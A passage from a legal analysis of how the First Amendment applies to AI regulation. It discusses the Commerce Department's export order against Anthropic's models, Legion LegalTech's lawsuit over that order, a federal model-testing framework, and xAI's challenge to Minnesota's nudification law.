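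Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory with access could eventually acquire the technology through distillation, by training its own model on the replies. But as the Harvard essay points out, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet Commerce's rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A free-speech challenge would present the government with a dilemma. Defending the order by pointing to dangerous answers would mean admitting a concern with content. If the government denied that concern, it would have trouble explaining why these two models needed a license when comparable ones did not. It could avoid the dilemma by showing that the models might carry out attacks themselves, but the public dispute was mostly about flaws the model had found and one piece of code it had written.

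### What courts require of a license to speak

Licensing is the classic prior restraint. Courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties after the fact because an official can suppress a work that no jury would have condemned, and the public may never learn what it missed.

The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Court struck down the licensing scheme. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, that any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly.

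Even a content-neutral permit rule needs clear standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court struck down an Ohio ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks for any reason he thought proper. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large events in parks. Chicago did not have to provide all of the *Freedman* safeguards, because its rule did not depend on the content of the events, but it needed standards definite enough for a court to review a refusal.

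| Safeguard | The June 12 order |
|---|---|
| Definite standards for granting a license | None in the letter, and none published |
| A brief restraint | The requirement applied "until further notice" and lasted 18 days |
| A prompt court ruling, with the burden on the censor | Commerce did not have to go to court |

The Export Control Reform Act also exempts export decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher objected to similar features of the encryption rules.

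A capability finding made privately, with no published standard, would therefore fail these tests if they applied. It would probably fail even the looser test from *Thomas*, since a judge cannot check whether officials followed an unwritten standard. Secret evidence is less of a problem because a court can examine classified test results in private, so Commerce could publish the standard and keep the details of an attack confidential.

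The government would mainly argue that these tests do not apply. The Court noted in *Lakewood* that a law requiring building permits poses little danger of censorship, even though someone could misuse it against a newspaper's new printing plant. Export licensing covers machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts, so it resembles a building permit law more than a film censorship board. This is a fair defense of the export system as a whole, but it is weaker for a letter that singled out one company's models, and weaker still if Commerce was controlling the models' answers.

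### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

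MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused Commerce of exceeding or violating the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency, but Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from that power. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs qualify for the exemption. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) relied on the same exemption in a case about sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the exemption as a bar on regulating information that the First Amendment protects.

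The exemption could help developers by protecting a model's answers without a constitutional ruling that they are speech. But Legion faced two obstacles. Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption. The Harvard essay also describes the exemption as covering preexisting materials, whereas a model writes its answer only after the user asks. The cases cited in *Sorrell* leave developers with a similar gap.

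The closest rule in the export regulations excludes software that its maker has already distributed widely. According to the Harvard essay, this is a plausible defense for Anthropic. But a court might well reject it because Fable 5's many users received answers, not copies of the software.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That removed the order Legion wanted the court to set aside, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments. Legion could have tried to continue the case by showing that Commerce was likely to issue a similar order again.

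### Test cases and deference

Some commentators want a court to decide the free-speech question. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the First Amendment issues the most important legal questions in AI. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could sue.

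The choice of plaintiff matters a great deal. Legion's developers in Canada would make poor plaintiffs because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Americans who lost access have those rights, but the order did not forbid them to use the models, and the government would blame their loss of access on Anthropic's inability to check nationality. A foreign researcher living in the United States who studies software flaws and publishes the results would be a stronger plaintiff because the order applied to that person directly. Anthropic could also have asserted its users' rights, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. But its chief executive had called days earlier for a government power to block dangerous models, so the company was not an obvious candidate to argue that such powers are unconstitutional.

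Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, compare the order to the encryption controls that EFF fought in the 1990s. They argue that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them on one company without clear and fair standards. EFF also objects that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no controls. The comparison with encryption is strongest on procedure and weaker on First Amendment coverage, because Bernstein, the plaintiff in the encryption case, had written his code himself.

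The government replies that judges should defer to it on exports and national security. Defense Distributed's first lawsuit supports this. The State Department ordered the company to take its printable gun files offline in 2013, after people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to Huang in the Harvard National Security Journal. The company sued two years later, calling the order a prior restraint. The trial judge declined to block it. According to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the judge ruled that the company had not shown officials lacked any colorable basis for treating internet posts as exports, and that the public interest favored the government. A divided appeals court agreed.

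That ruling was on temporary relief, and a file that anyone abroad can download is much easier to call an export than a chatbot's reply. More recent support comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September 2026 a divided appeals court in Washington held that national security justified excluding Claude from the military's supply chain. Judge Lin had rejected that justification in California a month earlier. But the government has more freedom in choosing its own suppliers than in deciding what the public may use.

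A court also needs a government assessment before it can defer to one. In *Holder*, Congress had made findings and a State Department official had given the court a sworn statement. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence or reasons. Commerce could have supplied both in court, and a judge would probably have given them considerable weight.

### The federal testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for the government to test models before release. Whether the framework covers a model depends on the model's capabilities. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. The government can then have up to 30 days to examine the model.

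The executive order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June 12 letter imposed just such a requirement. The administration reportedly finished the details of the framework in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

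A truly voluntary test restricts nobody's speech, but the Supreme Court can treat a nominally voluntary request as a restriction when officials back it with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Court treated these notices as an unconstitutional system of censorship, although distributors had no legal duty to obey them.

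The letter to Anthropic gives developers reason to fear refusing a request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to. The law firm HSF Kramer warns that staying out of the framework is risky for a developer because export controls could be imposed suddenly. But a developer relying on *Bantam Books* would have to show that officials were using threats to suppress speech. That would be difficult if the officials could point to a real danger of break-ins, and the court would again have to treat the model's outputs as speech.

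The framework uses an action trigger if the classified benchmark consists of simulated break-ins, and a knowledge trigger if it consists of written questions. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of benchmark it is, and a court cannot find out until somebody sues.

Publishing the criteria would solve much of the licensing problem, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Commerce do so. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If a rule used these scores, a developer could contest them and a judge could review them. The drafters would still need to define the gain over existing tools by what a model can break into. If the published standard were based on what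 the model can explain, challengers could point to content-based text, which Lutnick's letter lacked.

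## xAI v. Ellison and Minnesota's nudification law

The Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models before any court had ruled on it. A lawsuit in Minnesota may get further. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging a state law on software that makes fake nude pictures, and it relies on the same sentence in *Sorrell* that a developer would use against a capability trigger. A federal appeals court has put the law on hold during the appeal without explaining why.

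### What HF 1606 forbids

"Nudification" software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of that person undressed. In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they trusted had done this to them and to dozens of others. He had taken one of the photographs from a private Facebook account. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the first 11 days of a new editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

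Only one legislator voted against the bill, HF 1606, which Governor Tim Walz signed on May 7. It took effect on August 1. Under the text in Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, software "nudifies" an image or video if

- the result depicts an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not; and
- the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

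The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statutes, where the term includes the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The definition is not limited to women, so a picture edited to remove a man's shirt may count.

Minnesota's law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image, or from nudifying an image for them. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person in the image can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages.

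HF 1606 has no intent requirement, so a company is liable even if it forbade nudification and tried to prevent it. The law also applies regardless of consent, even when a woman edits a photograph of herself. But it exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so an artist could produce the same picture by hand in Photoshop.

It is unclear from the wording of HF 1606 when a company breaks the law. A service plainly breaks it by giving a user a nudified picture. The words "access" and "download" suggest that a company might also break it by distributing an app for making such pictures, before anyone has made one. HF 1606 is a ban on certain outputs if a company breaks it only by providing the pictures, but it is close to a capability trigger if distributing the app is enough.

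### xAI's complaint

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison in federal court on July 27. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Creating images is speech.
2. A law against a tool for creating images restricts that speech.
3. HF 1606 is content-based, because it applies only to services "capable of" certain alterations and officials have to look at a picture to enforce it.
4. Strict scrutiny therefore applies, and the law fails because it covers too much and other laws already address the harm.

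xAI cites *Sorrell* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) for the first step. In *Brown*, California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to children. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that video games are speech and struck down the law under strict scrutiny. In a footnote he added that whether a law applies to "creating, distributing, or consuming speech makes no difference."

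That footnote gives xAI the direct support for "creation" that *Sorrell* does not provide. But California's law did not restrict making games, so Scalia did not need the remark about creation to decide the case. And because human designers had made the games in *Brown*, he had no reason to ask whether a picture is speech when a model generates it from a user's short request.

xAI supports the second step with cases such as *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax law did not refer to what the newspapers printed. It is a real counterpart to Justice Kennedy's hypothetical law against buying ink.

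The third step uses the test from *McCullen*, under which a law is content based if officials must examine the message to tell whether the law was violated. Minnesota's law lets Grok add softer lighting or a dramatic landscape to a photograph but not a bare chest, and officials can tell which it added only by looking at the picture. *City of Austin* weakened this argument, but xAI can answer that Austin's officials only had to determine where the advertised thing was, whereas Minnesota's would have to determine what a picture depicts.

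Finally, xAI argues that HF 1606 is too broad because it covers pictures with no real nudity and makes no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work. Its examples include pictures of politicians in a boxing ring and of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude pictures without consent, but points out that a state law on deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already deal with this.

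Even commentators who dislike xAI have found some merit in its case. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls the law very badly drafted. The federal Justice Department also filed in support of xAI's challenge (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026), about two months after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Developers could cite against the government anything it said in the Minnesota case about AI outputs as speech.

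### Minnesota's answers

Minnesota's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, which the Attorney General's Office filed on August 14, 2026, responds to nearly every step of xAI's argument.

#### Whose speech it is

Minnesota argues first that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. xAI's complaint describes Grok's output as images and videos "that users create", and the state says offering people a tool does not express anything. In the cases xAI cites, the challengers were newspapers, candidates' supporters and religious canvassers, who were speaking for themselves.

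Minnesota also argues that xAI may not assert its users' rights. A company can sometimes raise other people's rights in a claim that a law is too broad, but only if its interests match theirs. xAI forbids users to nudify real people, bans those who do and has sued at least one of its users. Minnesota concludes that the company's interests conflict with those of anyone who wants such pictures.

This is a good argument about pictures that xAI forbids. It is weaker for pictures that xAI considers harmless but says the law also covers, such as the one of the shirtless strongman, because there the company and its users want the same thing.

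#### Whether the law regulates a tool or a picture

The state next argues that HF 1606 regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. It cites *Corley*, the DVD-copying case, and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the same copyright statute. The judges in *Green* compared circumvention software to lock picks for breaking into bookstores, and selling lock picks is not speech even when they are used to get at books.

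The state's comparison to a lock pick is flawed because HF 1606 identifies a forbidden feature by what appears in the finished picture, while a lock pick's function doesn't depend on the content of any expression. The state also cites the Third Circuit's decision on printable guns as holding that the gun files were not expressive, but the court did not decide that question.

Minnesota adds that nudity is not inherently expressive and that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike. But the Supreme Court's remarks about nudity came in cases about dancers in clubs, and it has treated pictures differently. In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), it struck down a ban on showing films with nudity at drive-in theaters visible from the street, because the city had singled out films by their content. Equal treatment of politicians and pop stars shows that the law favors no viewpoint, but under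 *Reed* a law can be content-based even if it favors no viewpoint. If a court accepts that Grok's pictures are somebody's speech, it will probably find HF 1606 content-based.

#### Whether the law covers too much

On intermediate scrutiny, Minnesota argues that existing laws come too late. Somebody has to find a fake picture before a platform can remove it, and more than half of victims don't know who made the picture of them. The state says the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the software makes the picture, even if only the user who requested it sees it. xAI contends that making a picture and spreading it involve different state interests.

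The state then defends the law's breadth point by point:

- A swimmer who poses in a small swimsuit has chosen to be seen that way. A fully dressed person whom software puts in the same swimsuit has not.
- Consenting adults can take a real nude photograph.
- Satirists can use Photoshop, and the law exempts parody anyway, because it covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe.

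The answer on consent shows that the burden on couples is small, but not that covering them protects anybody. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it could not exempt them. The answer on parody rests on a misreading of the definition, under which the test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the person in the picture. A viewer may know that a senator never entered a boxing ring and still assume that the bare chest is the senator's.

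Minnesota argues that the law would survive strict scrutiny because it targets one feature, which xAI admits it can switch off without disabling the rest of its image tool, Grok Imagine. This is one of the state's better arguments, but a developer usually cannot remove dangerous biological knowledge from a language model as cleanly.

#### The burden of a facial challenge

Minnesota's strongest argument may be that xAI has brought a facial challenge without the evidence such a challenge requires. xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. It gave no comparable figures for lawful pictures that HF 1606 would stop.

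Eighth Circuit precedent also helps the state. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the court applied strict scrutiny to the conviction of a man who had put a real child's face on a picture of adults having sex, and upheld the conviction. A law covering only such pictures would probably survive.

For pictures of adults, the state cites *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against spreading private sexual images. The state says *Casillas* makes such images unprotected, but the court applied strict scrutiny. It found that law narrow partly because prosecutors had to prove that the defendant acted intentionally and that the person depicted had not consented, and HF 1606 requires proof of neither.

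### Two refusals and an unexplained injunction

Three orders have decided only whether Minnesota may enforce the law in the meantime.

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's motion for a temporary restraining order (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). He reasoned that xAI's delay suggested the harm was not immediate, since the company filed the motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. The two-page order does not discuss the First Amendment claim.

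On September 4, after a hearing, Frank refused a preliminary injunction, again citing xAI's delay and its failure to show irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". According to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, he took into account that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex" and saying they would get full consideration. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, confirms that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day.

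On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

None of the three orders decided whether Grok's pictures are speech, whose speech they would be, whether HF 1606 is content-based, which level of scrutiny applies or whether the law would pass it. Ellison's office has correctly described the September ruling as a decision in the state's favor, but the ruling did not hold that the law is constitutional.

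The October order is also easy to overread, because it gives no reasons for other courts to follow. Judges normally consider the strength of an appeal before granting such an injunction, so some of them may well think xAI has a good case. The order is a little surprising, because the Eighth Circuit had recently required separate proof of irreparable harm even in First Amendment cases. In *Maixner v. Eidsness*, earlier in 2026, it reversed an injunction solely because that proof was missing. The judges may have disagreed with Frank about the harm or the delay, or they may have wanted to keep matters as they were while they studied the case.

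The Eighth Circuit could still decide the appeal without reaching the free-speech question. If it agreed with Frank about delay, it could affirm the ruling on that ground and send the case back to him.

### What the company has to know

First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. HF 1606 imposes strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

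Suppose users of a service try to nudify someone a million times in a year, and a filter stops 99.9% of the attempts. The service would still produce 1,000 forbidden pictures, and the maximum penalty would be $500 million. A cautious company would respond by blocking far more than the law requires, perhaps every edit that shows a real person's skin. Such a rule would also block beach photographs, medical illustrations and a good deal of political satire.

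The Supreme Court worried about the same reaction in *Smith v. California*, which involved a Los Angeles bookseller. Minnesota can distinguish *Smith* because it was a criminal case about someone who sold other people's books, while HF 1606 is a civil law and Grok makes the pictures itself. But a $500,000 penalty per picture can deter a company as effectively as a criminal fine.

Minnesota cites no case on this point. The state argues that a company able to count its illegal pictures clearly knows about them and cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". That would be a good argument for liability based on recklessness, but it doesn't explain why the state needs a rule that also covers a company whose excellent filter failed once.

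A court could avoid most of the problem by requiring proof that the company knew of the forbidden use or recklessly ignored it. The state could still act against services that advertise nudification, and perhaps against Grok if its safeguards were as poor as Minnesota alleges.

### Finished pictures and latent abilities

If the Eighth Circuit rules on the merits, the ruling's effect on biological or cyber thresholds would depend first on whether the court treats HF 1606 as a rule about pictures or about a tool.

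If Minnesota's law is about images, enforcement starts with an image that a user has obtained, which a judge can examine. A capability trigger applies earlier, to what a model could produce on request. A state could therefore argue that a ruling against Minnesota concerns completed expression and does not extend to rules based on a model's capabilities.

*Brown* weakens that distinction. California defined a violent game partly by whether "the range of options available to a player" included killing or maiming a human figure, so a game could qualify even if a player could finish it without hurting anyone. The Supreme Court treated the law as a regulation of the game's content, even though it depended on what a player could do. A developer could argue that a knowledge trigger likewise regulates content because it depends on what a user could read.

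The state would reply that designers wrote every option in those games, whereas nobody writes a model's abilities in one by one. That difference probably matters more to whether the ability is the developer's speech than to whether the rule is about content.

If the Eighth Circuit accepted that HF 1606 regulates a tool's features, the ruling would help states defend capability triggers more than output bans. A capability trigger applies before anyone has asked the model a question, so it is less connected to any particular message than a rule about a finished picture.

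### Pictures and instructions

A nudified picture harms a person by depicting them, without anyone having to act on it. The state's concern is therefore closely tied to what the image shows. This makes HF 1606 harder to call content-neutral than a rule about weapons instructions, which cause harm only through the resulting weapon.

Minnesota can rely on exceptions to First Amendment protection more easily than a state with a knowledge trigger can. Some of the pictures fall into old categories of unprotected speech, such as obscenity and child pornography, and others resemble the false or private images for which courts have long allowed lawsuits. If Minnesota won because so many of the pictures were already unprotected, a state with a knowledge trigger could still lose.

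A loss for Minnesota would do little to weaken the legal case for an action trigger for hacking, because a break-in causes damage even if no one sees the model's output.

### Strict liability and a duty to test

A developer that reviews its model properly complies with the sample clauses, even if a terrorist later gets useful advice from the model. Under HF 1606, by contrast, a company can take every reasonable precaution and still owe $500,000. If the Eighth Circuit struck down HF 1606 only because it lacks a state-of-mind requirement, the ruling would leave safety review laws largely unaffected.

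Private lawsuits about AI show a similar contrast. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that strict product liability holds a developer liable for harm caused by a defect, while negligence depends on fault. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was much closer to negligence. A legislature that fined developers for every dangerous answer would have Minnesota's problem on a much larger scale, because a language model answers questions on every subject.

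A state-of-mind requirement might even strengthen the case for mandatory testing. If a company is liable only for dangers it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. A duty to test removes that reason, and the results could show what the company knew when it released the model.

### Privacy and mass casualties

Preventing mass deaths is a more important interest than protecting privacy, but that may help a state less than it expects. xAI concedes that Minnesota's interest is legitimate, so the dispute is mainly about whether the law fits that interest rather than how important the interest is.

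Minnesota has stronger evidence of harm than a state defending a biological threshold would have. Minnesota can point to named victims, police cases and an estimate of millions of pictures, while the other state would rely on test scores and expert predictions about a possible attack. In *Brown*, Scalia required California to show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children, and wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice." He applied strict scrutiny without allowing for the severity of the predicted harm. A court facing a credible risk of an epidemic would surely want to consider severity, but it would have to go beyond *Brown* to do so.

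A state with a biological capability threshold has a stronger argument than Minnesota for acting before harm occurs. Minnesota compares removing pictures after the fact to catching a leak in buckets. But a victim can still sue, and a platform can take a picture down. Those remedies do little for people who have died of an engineered disease. If the Eighth Circuit accepted Minnesota's argument for acting early, a state could use it with more force in a case about pathogens.

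### Possible grounds for a decision

The reason the Eighth Circuit gives will matter more to AI safety laws than which side wins.

| If the court decides that ... | Effect on a knowledge trigger | Effect on an action trigger |
|---|---|---|
| xAI waited too long or showed no irreparable harm | None | None |
| xAI has no speech of its own and can't represent its users | Helps the state, and users may have to sue for themselves | Helps the state |
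| HF 1606 regulates a tool's features | Helps the state considerably | Helps the state |
| HF 1606 is content-based because officials must look at pictures | Hurts the state | Little |
| Liability requires knowledge or recklessness | Little, if the duty is only to test | Little, if the duty is only to test |
| The law is too broad because it covers consent and satire | Little, though it would encourage exceptions for researchers | Little |

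The second row would matter most to developers that train their models to refuse questions about weapons. On Minnesota's theory, such a developer could not invoke the rights of users who want the answers it has chosen to withhold, so a user such as a vaccine researcher would have to bring the case.

Even a broad ruling would bind only courts in the Eighth Circuit's seven states, which do not include California, New York or Illinois. Judges elsewhere would probably still read it closely, because there are few appellate decisions on generative AI.
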